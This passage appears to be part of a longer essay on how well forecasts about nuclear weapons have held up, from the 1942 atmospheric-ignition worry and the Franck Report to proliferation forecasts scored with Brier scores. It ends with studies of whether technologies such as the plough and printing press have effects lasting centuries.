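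The most important physical forecast concerned whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the whole planet. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb's heat might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Aston had written twenty years earlier that the chance of detonating all the water on earth was too remote to take seriously. Oppenheimer reported Teller's concern to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run such a risk. The physicists calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and found that Teller had seen a danger only because his assumptions were very cautious.

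They were right, but Ord questions whether they had checked carefully enough, because secrecy prevented any outside review and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to go ahead. He compares this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute almost nothing. The designers in 1954 needed an exact figure, whereas Teller's colleagues only had to show that the air would lose heat faster than it gained it. But a mistake by Teller's colleagues would have killed everyone, and the atmosphere's survival does not show that their confidence was justified by what they knew in 1942.

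### What the scientists expected of governments

Some of the same people tried to forecast what governments would do with the bomb. In July 1944 Bohr warned Roosevelt that without an agreement to control the new weapon, any temporary advantage might give way to a "perpetual menace to human security". He wanted the Americans and British to approach the Soviet Union before anyone used the bomb, hoping to avoid an arms race. Churchill rejected the idea at once. Ord writes that Bohr had convinced Roosevelt, but in September Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note rejecting the proposal and ordering inquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

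The arms race happened, and it is unknown whether Bohr's remedy would have prevented it. Ord argues that trying it would have done little harm, since Soviet spies already had much of the information, but neither Roosevelt nor Churchill knew that. The United States did propose international control in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Cold War was beginning and the plan failed. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that historians also blame secrecy, American domestic politics and governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty.

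In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Leo Szilard, wrote what is now known as the Franck Report. They urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead of dropping it on Japan without warning. They also made several predictions, which varied widely in accuracy.

The Franck Report predicted that a nuclear arms race would start no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The report also predicted that the United States would lose so much trust by a surprise attack on Japan that an agreement on control would become much harder to reach. No agreement followed, but Soviet physicists had been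 working on a bomb since 1943, so the race might have started anyway. In July 1945, Teller held nearly the opposite view, that using the bomb might show people how terrible it was and make nuclear peace more likely. Both effects may be real, as Ord says, but later events don't show which was larger.

Franck and his colleagues also wrote that they lived with a vision of Pearl Harbor repeated a thousandfold in every major American city. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Some atomic scientists, including Szilard, had suggested that such weapons might bring peace by making war too destructive, but many well-informed people expected the reverse. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years unless governments restricted nuclear arms. Governments banned most tests in 1963,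 but the arms race continued, and the ten years passed without nuclear war.

The scientists predicted the nuclear arms race well, since this required only the ordinary assumption that rivals copy one another's weapons. Their predictions about whether anyone would use the weapons were poor, because that depended on the decisions of a few leaders in a few crises.

### Von Neumann's essay and the price of power

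In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb and on early computers, tried to look 25 years ahead. He argued that earlier societies had absorbed new technology by spreading over more territory, and that the earth was now too small for this to continue. He thought weapons, industry and perhaps weather control would affect the whole planet while governments remained national. He refused to predict whether there would be a war before 1980.

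In 1955, when a large computer contained 10,000 vacuum tubes, John von Neumann correctly expected computers to take over much industrial control, accounting and planning. He also wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. His estimate was probably too high for that date, but the mechanism was correct, and he saw that a warmer climate would change sea levels and the habitability of coasts. He cited the warming as evidence that people could control the climate if they wanted to, and did not see it as a problem.

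Von Neumann's largest mistakes came from extrapolating engineering progress too far. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades, "just like the unmetered air", with coal and oil used mainly as raw materials for chemicals. He also expected people to intervene in the climate on a vast scale in that period, and meteorologists to soon know enough to predict the results. Six years later, two of Edward Lorenz's computer runs diverged, showing how quickly such forecasts can fail. Von Neumann had also feared that weather control would become a weapon, and the American military did seed clouds from 1967 to 1972 to wash out supply routes in Southeast Asia, though this fell far short of the climate control he had expected.

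Cheap energy was a popular forecast at the US Atomic Energy Commission, which von Neumann had just joined. In September 1954 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians still argue about whether he meant fission or a secret fusion programme, but the forecast failed either way. Fusion has yet to supply any customer. The two newest American fission reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost around $35 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion, and started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late.

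Strauss could have avoided his mistake, because engineers in 1954 already knew that uranium fuel was cheap but that customers mostly pay for building the station and for the wires that carry the power. In 1951, C. Guy Suits, who directed research at General Electric, had publicly dismissed the idea that nuclear energy would be an economic revolution. How far construction costs would rise was harder to foresee, because it depended partly on later safety rules, public opposition and delays.

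Von Neumann ended by writing that experience shows that the political and social changes caused by technology cannot be predicted, and that most contemporary "first guesses" about them are wrong. He concluded that it was unreasonable to ask for a complete remedy beforehand, and recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He rejected banning dangerous technologies because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and because attempts to keep military science secret had rarely worked for more than about five years. He argued that a ban would need a world authority so powerful that its existence would mean governments had already solved the underlying problem. He also thought that industrial societies would refuse to stop inventing unless a catastrophe had already disillusioned them.

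Von Neumann argued persuasively in his 1955 essay that no complete remedy exists in advance. The essay's own predictions support this, because a government that had planned for free energy and a controllable climate would have prepared for the wrong problems. But governments could still adopt partial remedies early. Von Neumann knew that several more countries might build nuclear weapons, and a government could have acted on that without knowing what the world would look like in 1980.

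### Nuclear winter

For thirty-seven years after the first atomic bombs, almost no one foresaw that smoke from a nuclear war might cool the Earth. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who were studying how a nuclear war would affect the air, realised that smoke from burning forests, cities and oil could block much of the sunlight. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* that called the result "nuclear winter". In their simple model, a large war cooled the interiors of continents to well below freezing for months, even in summer. Crops would then fail in countries that had not been bombed.

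Other scientists have disputed the size of the effect ever since. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model in 1986 and found a milder cooling, because the oceans supply heat. From 2007 Alan Robock and others used modern climate models and found that smoke could stay in the upper atmosphere for years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot reached the upper atmosphere than Robock's group had assumed. A team led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. The size of the effect depends heavily on how cities burn, which nobody can test. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* treats the consequences as highly uncertain, but allows that nuclear winter could kill more people than blast,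 radiation and fallout.

Nuclear winter was not foreseen, but it probably could have been. The bombing of Hamburg and Hiroshima had shown that cities burn in firestorms, and scientists knew that volcanic dust cools the earth. In 1955 von Neumann discussed volcanic cooling and nuclear war within a few pages of each other, but he did not connect them. He calculated that dust from the Krakatoa eruption of 1883 could have lowered the world's temperature by six degrees Fahrenheit if it had stayed up for fifteen years. In 1966 E. S. Batten studied the effect of nuclear dust on the climate at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. He mentioned large fires and said that their effects needed more research.

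Forecasters in the 1950s could therefore have predicted that a large nuclear war might cool the earth and threaten harvests, but not by how much. Military planners estimated the damage their weapons would do to targets, and meteorologists had little reason to study burning cities. Governments built tens of thousands of warheads with an incomplete estimate of what using them would do.

### Whether the bomb prevented a great-power war

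The nuclear war that could cause a nuclear winter has not happened, and historians and political scientists disagree about whether nuclear weapons prevented it. Two world wars broke out within twenty-five years of each other, but the United States and the Soviet Union then faced each other for four decades without fighting directly. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period "the long peace" in 1986.

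Those who credit the bomb with keeping the peace argue that it changed what leaders could expect from a war. In 1914 a government could hope for a quick victory, but in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 both Kennedy and Khrushchev knew that a war might destroy both their countries within days, and both looked for a way to avoid it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further, arguing in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make the world safer.

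John Mueller, another political scientist, called nuclear weapons essentially irrelevant in a 1988 article in *International Security*. He argued that the great powers had already learned from the Second World War how ruinous such a war was, that the winners were content with what they had, and that Soviet leaders preferred supporting revolutions abroad to attacking the West directly. Nuclear weapons made the prospect of another such war worse, but he thought this added little to the deterrent. He compared it to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window instead of a fifth-floor one, since few people who value their lives would do either.

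This argument seems hasty. Robert Jervis replied in the same issue that the winner of a conventional war can think it was worth fighting, whereas neither side could expect to protect itself in a nuclear war. The memory of war is also a weak safeguard. Von Neumann observed in 1955 that the revulsion after the First World War lasted only twenty years before giving way in a political crisis. But Mueller is right that the peace has several possible causes, including American alliances, trade and a divided Germany. Their effects are hard to separate from those of nuclear weapons because they all arrived together and there was no Cold War without the weapons for comparison.

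Statistics also leave it unclear whether the period since 1945 has been unusually peaceful. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset modelled the timing and size of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 as the output of a random process that never changes. The model often produced long quiet periods like the present one. Clauset estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically as a real change.

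A simpler calculation shows why so much time is needed. If wars between great powers start at random, once every fifty years on average, the chance of seeing none for eighty-one years is e^(−81/50), or about 20 percent. The chance falls to 5 percent, a common threshold for statistical significance, only after about 150 years without such a war.

Failing to detect a change is not evidence that nothing changed. Using a different method, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård found signs in 2020 that wars had become less deadly from about 1965. Even proof that the peace was real would not establish what caused it.

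The total effect also depends on wars that might yet happen. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since the Soviet test of 1949, the world would still have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding one for the seventy-seven years to 2026. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would have been 93 percent. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore only weak evidence for the lower risk over the higher, although they differ by a factor of ten. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* finds that published estimates of the likelihood rest largely on intuition and run from zero to certainty. Someone who thinks that the bomb prevented a third world war may therefore still think it harmful overall, if the remaining risk is high enough. After eighty-one years, it is still unclear whether the invention did more good than harm, and a forecaster in 1945 had much less evidence.

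### Ten thousand years at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The American government has nevertheless had to plan for a much more distant future. Since 1999 it has buried plutonium-contaminated waste from the weapons programme at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in a bed of salt about 650 metres under the New Mexico desert. The Environmental Protection Agency requires the site to contain the waste for 10,000 years, about twice as long as writing has existed.

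The physical part of the forecast is easy. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so the share left after 10,000 years is 2^(−10,000/24,100), or 75 percent. Geologists are also fairly confident about the salt, which has been there for about 250 million years. The main danger is that someone unaware of the waste drills into it, perhaps while looking for oil, gas or potash.

In the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories, which assessed the site's safety, asked sixteen experts in four teams to forecast who might dig there and why. They included social scientists, a former bomb designer and the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. The teams first described possible future societies. Some were richer and more technically advanced than the present one, and others had collapsed or forgotten what lay underground. In one scenario the region had left the United States. The experts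 then estimated probabilities, such as for how long knowledge of the site would last and how much people would drill. Giving numbers made the experts' assumptions explicit, but no forecaster has a track record over thousands of years that would show whether to trust the estimates.

A second panel of thirteen experts worked in two teams on how to warn intruders. Languages change beyond recognition within a couple of thousand years, so the panel proposed warnings in several languages, along with pictures of frightened faces. One team designed threatening landscapes, including a field of giant stone thorns, to frighten people who could not read any of the warnings. But a monument might also attract intruders. Robbers opened the tombs in the pyramids, though the builders surely did not want anyone to.

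In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency chose a much simpler way to judge whether the site was safe. Its rules require the Department of Energy, which runs the site, to consider changes in geology and climate but otherwise to assume that the future will resemble the present. The department must assume that drilling will continue at the surrounding basin's average rate over the past hundred years. The agency wrote this "no change" baseline into law because it had no forecast that could beat it. Oil companies have since drilled so many new wells in the basin that the rate used in the department's safety calculations roughly doubled between 1996 and 2019.

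## How accurate forecasts of nuclear proliferation have been

We can check forecasts of nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, against events since 1949. Most of the forecasts on record are American and looked about ten years ahead. A few people also answered questions about the next twenty-five years.

### From the Soviet bomb to Kennedy's warning

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) reviews sixty years of forecasts of nuclear proliferation, using declassified American documents and English-language scholarship. In their first estimate of the Soviet programme, in 1946, American intelligence analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this in a report in August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. The Franck Report, written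 by scientists in 1945, had been more accurate, with a guess of three or four years.

After 1949 most of the errors were overestimates. In 1957 the analysts expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. They also said Canada, France and Sweden could build nuclear weapons within ten years, but only France did.

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. He listed China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. A month later Kennedy warned at a press conference that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

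Ten years after McNamara's memorandum, only two countries on his list, China and Israel, had nuclear weapons. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built a few bombs and then dismantled them. The other four countries on the list never built any. At the end of the 1970s there were at most eight nuclear-armed countries, and in 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

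Yusuf finds that forecasters were usually too pessimistic, and that independent experts were worse than the intelligence agencies. In 1966, for example, the British writer Leonard Beaton thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Every country that built the bomb had appeared on somebody's list beforehand, but the lists were long, so this is weak evidence of foresight. In 1975 the CIA named ten countries with the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives, and two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, went on to build weapons. Timing was even harder to predict, and almost nobody expected India to declare itself a nuclear power in 1998.

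Some forecasts were accurate. In 1960 the analysts expected China to test between 1962 and 1964, and it did so in October 1964, although they had revised their estimate more than once before then. In 1966 they named India as the only country in a position to develop nuclear weapons over the next several years, and India was the next country to test.

### Why the warnings overshot

Forecasters in the 1950s and early 1960s focused on which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. Yusuf gives this as the main reason for their pessimism. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, concluded from measures of industry and technology that twelve countries could make plutonium weapons within five years. That year Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that every country able to make atomic weapons had done so. Canada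 was already an exception. Beaton and his co-author John Maddox estimated in 1962 that Canada could have built a bomb by 1957, and described the mood there as hostile to the idea.

In his memorandum, McNamara also rated countries' motivation to build a bomb, which Kennedy did not mention at his press conference. He rated China's motivation as high, Israel's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and that of the other five as low or unclear. Of these eight, only China and Israel had the bomb ten years later. McNamara also rated Egypt's motivation as highly as Israel's, and Egypt never built a bomb, but his ratings were still a much better guide than a count of capable countries.

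*The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) argues that a shared view of history also kept experts from noticing their mistakes. Nearly all American experts assumed that the number of nuclear states would keep rising, though they disagreed about whether this would make the world more dangerous or, as Kenneth Waltz thought, safer. Pelopidas blames this assumption partly on the word "proliferation", which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter borrowed in 1961 from biology, where it refers to cells multiplying by division. Unlike a dividing cell, a government has to choose to build a bomb and can change its mind.

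Forecasts of widespread proliferation fit the historical record badly. The broadest count Pelopidas found includes 39 states that had engaged in nuclear activities that might have led to a weapon. Twenty-eight had given up by 2010 and ten had succeeded. Egypt started a programme in the 1950s and dropped it around 1970, even though by then it had lost a war to Israel and knew more about the Israeli programme. Experts remembered the countries that surprised them by getting the bomb, but forgot the cases where a country unexpectedly gave up.

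These counts are better evidence than the argument about the word "proliferation". Healey and the National Planning Association made their pessimistic claims in 1960, a year before Wohlstetter borrowed the word, so the metaphor cannot have started the habit of pessimistic forecasting, though it may have helped the habit last. Pelopidas accepts that the metaphor was not the only source.

Some warnings may have proved wrong because people acted on them. Kennedy made his forecast while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and McNamara's memorandum compared how nuclear weapons would spread with and without one. The test ban followed later in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, opened for signature in 1968. The United States also promised to defend its allies, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work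 that could have led to a bomb. If such steps limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, Kennedy's forecast was self-defeating, like the prediction by Marx that Merton thought had encouraged workers to organise.

Any failed warning can be excused by saying that it prompted policies that stopped proliferation, so this defence needs evidence that a country wanted the bomb and stopped pursuing it because of those policies. South Korea fits this description fairly clearly, but Canada already had little interest in a bomb of its own long before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. Self-defeating warnings therefore explain part of the error, but forecasters also listed countries that were never likely to build a bomb.

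### The difficulty of scoring old forecasts

Kennedy described a possibility without saying how likely it was. If he meant a 10 percent chance, the outcome is hardly evidence against his forecast. Luke Muehlhauser repeatedly ran into this problem when he looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He describes the search in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how much to rely on such forecasts.

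Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast would be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough to check, and the actual figure was about 370. Even when a forecast is precise, the data needed to check it may be missing decades later. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and they often had little reason to be careful because nobody had planned to check their answers. Muehlhauser also found few simple baselines to compare the forecasts with, and few studies that could show why one method did better than another. He was unsure how much any of this applied to his own organisation's forecasts.

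The Brier score accounts for how confident forecasters were, provided that they stated probabilities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose someone in 1963 gave China a 90 percent chance of having the bomb within ten years. China succeeded, so the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If China had failed, the score would have been (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A forecaster's overall score is the average across their forecasts, and lower is better.

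McNamara's score depends on the probabilities missing from his list. If he was certain that all eight countries would have the bomb within ten years, he was wrong about six of them and his Brier score is 6/8, or 0.75 (lower is better). If he gave each country a 50 percent chance, his score is 0.25. A forecast of "no change" for all eight would also have scored 0.25, because only China and Israel got the bomb. To beat that baseline, McNamara would have had to turn his ranking of motives into different probabilities for different countries.

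### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Muehlhauser knew of one set of forecasts that avoided many of these problems and would mostly come due by 2022. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected them as a small addition to a larger study of expert judgement. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

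Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that each of 21 candidate countries would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Four of the first group and eleven of the second were specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread, and the rest were well-educated people from other fields. The researchers left out countries such as Iceland because including them would have made the task too easy.

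Over 25 years the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 questions, a base rate of 12 percent. A forecaster who always said "no change" would score 1 on those five questions and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.12. A forecaster who gave the base rate for every country would score 0.10. This is a demanding baseline, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the base rate.

The specialists beat both baselines at 10 and 25 years. Their average Brier score over all three periods was 0.034, against 0.057 for the others.

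| Average Brier score | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

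The specialists were better at telling which countries would go nuclear, and did not simply predict that everyone would get the bomb. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9 percent to those that did not, compared with 52 and 13 percent for the others. When specialists put a chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. One forecaster explained in 1997 that many states could build the bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and that the places to worry about were South Asia and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues think most of the specialists reasoned in much this way, considering motives as well as capability, which many forecasters in the early 1960s had failed to do.

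In 1997 Tetlock also asked about 40 possible changes to national borders, including secessions. Nine of them happened within 25 years. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the other forecasters, with an average score of 0.097 against 0.092, though both groups beat the baselines. Errors grew with time about 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. The researchers suggest that the science behind a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind a secession. A bomb programme also takes years and requires reactors or enrichment plants, which observers can monitor.

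The evidence is thin, as the researchers emphasise. The samples were small, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and had to round anything close to zero down to zero, so 65 percent of answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period was fairly calm.

Another weakness is that the five positive answers come from only three events, the tests by India and Pakistan in May 1998 and by North Korea in 2006. Two of these countries count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. The study's main statistical test also treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, although a country that tests within five years has also tested within ten and twenty-five. The specialists' advantage is probably real, but it is less certain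 than the test implies. The study still refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything in world politics 25 years ahead.

### How risk adds up

Forecasters who estimate a risk over both five years and a century also have to keep the two estimates consistent. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1 percent chance of nuclear war every year therefore implies a 63.4 percent chance of at least one in a century (1 − 0.99^100). Adding the yearly chances would give 100 percent. Someone who barely adjusts the one-year estimate might say 1 or 2 percent, which is a far more dangerous mistake.

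The forecasters in Tetlock's study raised their estimates for longer periods, but usually by too little. Specialists in nuclear proliferation came closest to the formula.

Their forecasts of nuclear war, which Tetlock asked for only in 1997, show a similar difference. On average, the specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5 percent within ten years and 40 percent within a hundred, which is consistent with a constant risk of 5 percent per decade. The others said 13 percent and 42 percent, although a constant risk of 13 percent per decade would add up to 75 percent in a century. This does not prove that they reasoned badly, because they may have expected the danger to decline, and averages can hide disagreements between individuals.

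No nuclear war happened between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists, who had given one a lower probability, scored better than the other forecasters. If a war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse (0.85 versus 0.73). Tetlock and colleagues conclude that one catastrophe can overturn a good record if the best forecasters thought it less likely than everyone else did. They recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with a logarithmic rule, which penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

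### Forecasts made since 2024

Many experts again expect nuclear weapons to spread. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed about 350 strategists and other experts in late 2024. Nearly three quarters expected Iran to have nuclear weapons within ten years, and about 40 percent expected South Korea to have them, up from about 25 percent a year earlier. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Someone who thought a South Korean bomb 55 percent likely would have given the same answer as someone who was sure of it.

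The forecasts about Iran rested largely on capability. In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Iran was probably one or two weeks from being able to make enough material for a bomb, but in March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building one. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. If Iran has no bomb in 2035, it will be hard to tell whether the forecasters were wrong or whether others prevented an Iranian bomb because they feared it. The attacks may also have made Iranian leaders want a bomb more.

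Forecasts about South Korea depend more on motives, especially on doubts that the United States would risk a nuclear war to defend it. In polls, around 70 percent or more of South Koreans say they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. But experts in the 1970s and early 1980s also expected American promises of protection to lose credibility. Partly for that reason, they named South Korea, Taiwan and Japan as the countries most likely to build nuclear weapons next, and none of the three has done so.

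The historical rate of proliferation gives a rough check on forecasts. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons in the eighty-one years since 1945, or about one every eight years. At that pace, the chance of at least one newcomer in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−10/8.1), or about 71 percent. Only Pakistan and North Korea have joined since 1980, and at that slower pace the chance is about 35 percent. The recent pace seems more relevant because the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspections now exist. A forecaster who gives a probability well above 35 percent should be able to explain what has changed.

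### From twenty-five years to a century

Tetlock and colleagues tried to extend their results to longer periods by fitting curves to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years. On these curves, forecasts of nuclear proliferation a hundred years ahead would still be more accurate than always saying 50 percent, while forecasts of border changes would lose that advantage a little after fifty years. Three points are weak evidence for a curve that extends to four times the longest period measured. Always saying 50 percent is also a weak baseline for rare events, since it always scores 0.25, where lower is better, and predicting "no change" scored 0.12 over 25 years.

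Forecasters cannot simply extend the base rate to longer periods either. If each candidate kept a 12 percent chance of getting the bomb in every 25 years, about 40 percent of them would have it after a century. This assumes the same countries remain candidates under the same conditions. In 1988 Tetlock did not ask about Ukraine or Kazakhstan, because both were part of the Soviet Union. Less than four years later they were independent countries with thousands of Soviet warheads on their territory, though they then gave the warheads up.

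Who will have nuclear weapons in 2126 depends partly on which countries exist by then, and specialists had no advantage in forecasting borders even five years ahead. The 25-year results support using specialists' judgement for decisions whose effects will appear within a few decades. The study's only century-long forecasts are about nuclear war, and nobody can fully score them until 2097.

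## Whether a technology's effects last for centuries

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2126, but scholars can study how much influence centuries-old technologies still have. An effect matters over centuries only if it persists long after its cause has gone. Three well-known claims of such persistence concern the plough, the printing press and the stirrup.

### The plough, the press and the stirrup

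In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that the plough had shaped the roles of men and women. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than working with a hoe, so where people used ploughs, men did more of the farming and women worked mostly at home. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested whether this difference had outlasted plough farming. They used ethnographers' records to estimate what share of each country's population descends from plough users, and compared this with women's participation in the workforce in 2000.

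Women were less likely to work in countries where more people had ancestors who farmed with ploughs. Jaime Sevilla's *Persistence*, a review of seven studies of long-run effects for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), reports that one standard deviation more plough ancestry was associated with about a third of a standard deviation less female participation in the labour force.

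Plough users may have differed from other farmers in ways unrelated to ploughing. Alesina and his colleagues therefore also compared places where the land suited crops that benefit from ploughing, such as wheat, with places where it suited crops that benefit less, such as millet. They also studied the children of immigrants in the United States and Europe, who grow up under the same laws and in the same economy but have different ancestors.

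People have used ploughs for thousands of years, but the study's data show at most about two centuries of persistence, because 95 percent of its ethnographic observations date from between 1800 and 1950. In *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*, Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) suggests checking whether plough countries already had more unequal gender roles in 1900. If they did not, the plough is unlikely to explain the gap today.

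Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) compared European cities that had a printing press before 1500 with similar cities that did not. The cities with a press grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600. For example, if a city without a press grew by 30 percent, a similar city with one would have grown by 48 percent.

Dittmar found that the printing cities had not grown faster before they got their presses, which is some evidence against the possibility that printers chose cities that were about to prosper. He also used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. Early printers kept their methods fairly secret and the craft spread outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early, for reasons that arguably had little to do with their prospects. This design is stronger than the plough study's main comparison because Dittmar could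 observe the same cities before and after they got presses, but his main result covers only the first century afterwards.

The claim about the stirrup rests on documents and archaeology instead of statistics. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White Jr. argued that stirrups helped to create feudalism. They braced a rider in the saddle, so he could hold a lance under his arm and strike with the combined weight of man and horse. White thought that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw this advantage in the early eighth century. Equipping one horseman cost about as much as twenty oxen, so Charles took land from the Church and gave it to men who promised to fight for him on horseback. In White's account, these men became a class of landed warriors.

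Critics disputed nearly every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton complained in 1963 that he had drawn a long chain of deductions from very little evidence. Bernard Bachrach pointed out in 1970 that many of Charles's campaigns were sieges, in which cavalry is little use. Archaeologists had found stirrups in only 13 of about 700 eighth-century male graves in Germany. In the Bayeux Tapestry, made more than three centuries after Charles took power, many Norman horsemen still hold their spears overhead or throw them.

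The Anglo-Saxons also had stirrups but kept fighting mainly on foot. White knew this and wrote that a new device opens a door without compelling anyone to go through it. That seems right, but it means the stirrup was at most one of several conditions for feudalism. Historians cannot measure how much it contributed because they have only one Frankish kingdom to study.

### How neighbouring places can mislead

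Economists who compare hundreds of places may have fewer independent cases than they think, so they may not fully escape White's problem of having a single case. Timothy Conley and Morgan Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, give two reasons. First, many features of places follow broad geographical trends. Incomes are higher in northern Italy than in the south, for example, so anything else that varies from north to south will appear related to income. Second, neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so data on a hundred towns may contain only as much information as data on a handful of unrelated ones.

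To show how much this matters, Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value. The two variables were random and unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values. Economists usually call a result significant if its *t*-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is above about 2 in size. Unrelated variables should pass that test about 5 percent of the time. With no correction for the similarity between neighbours, 38 percent of the simulations passed, and 8 percent gave *t*-statistics above 4.

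Conley and Kelly then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 persistence studies. Their procedure removes broad geographical patterns, then groups the places into a few large clusters, usually four, and allows for similarities among places in the same cluster. Most of the original studies had reported *p*-values of around 0.001 or less, meaning that a link at least as strong would appear at most about once in a thousand times if there were no effect. Under the new procedure, only two of the 30 results were significant at the 5 percent level, and two more at the 10 percent level. None of these four results was about a technology, and the two strongest concerned the Spanish Inquisition and folklore.

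The plough study is among the 30. World region and distance from the equator account for 63 percent of the differences in plough use between countries, which leaves little variation for separating the plough's effect from that of everything else that differs by region. When Conley and Kelly replaced plough use with random noise that had a similar geographical pattern, the noise was statistically significant in 30 percent of simulations using the study's original method. The *p*-value for actual plough use was below 0.001 in the original analysis, but it rose to 0.045 with simple controls for region and latitude, and to 0.18 with the full procedure.

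These results do not rule out the effects. With four clusters, a *t*-statistic has to exceed 3.2 instead of 2 to be significant, so a real effect of moderate size can easily miss significance. Conley and Kelly emphasise that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

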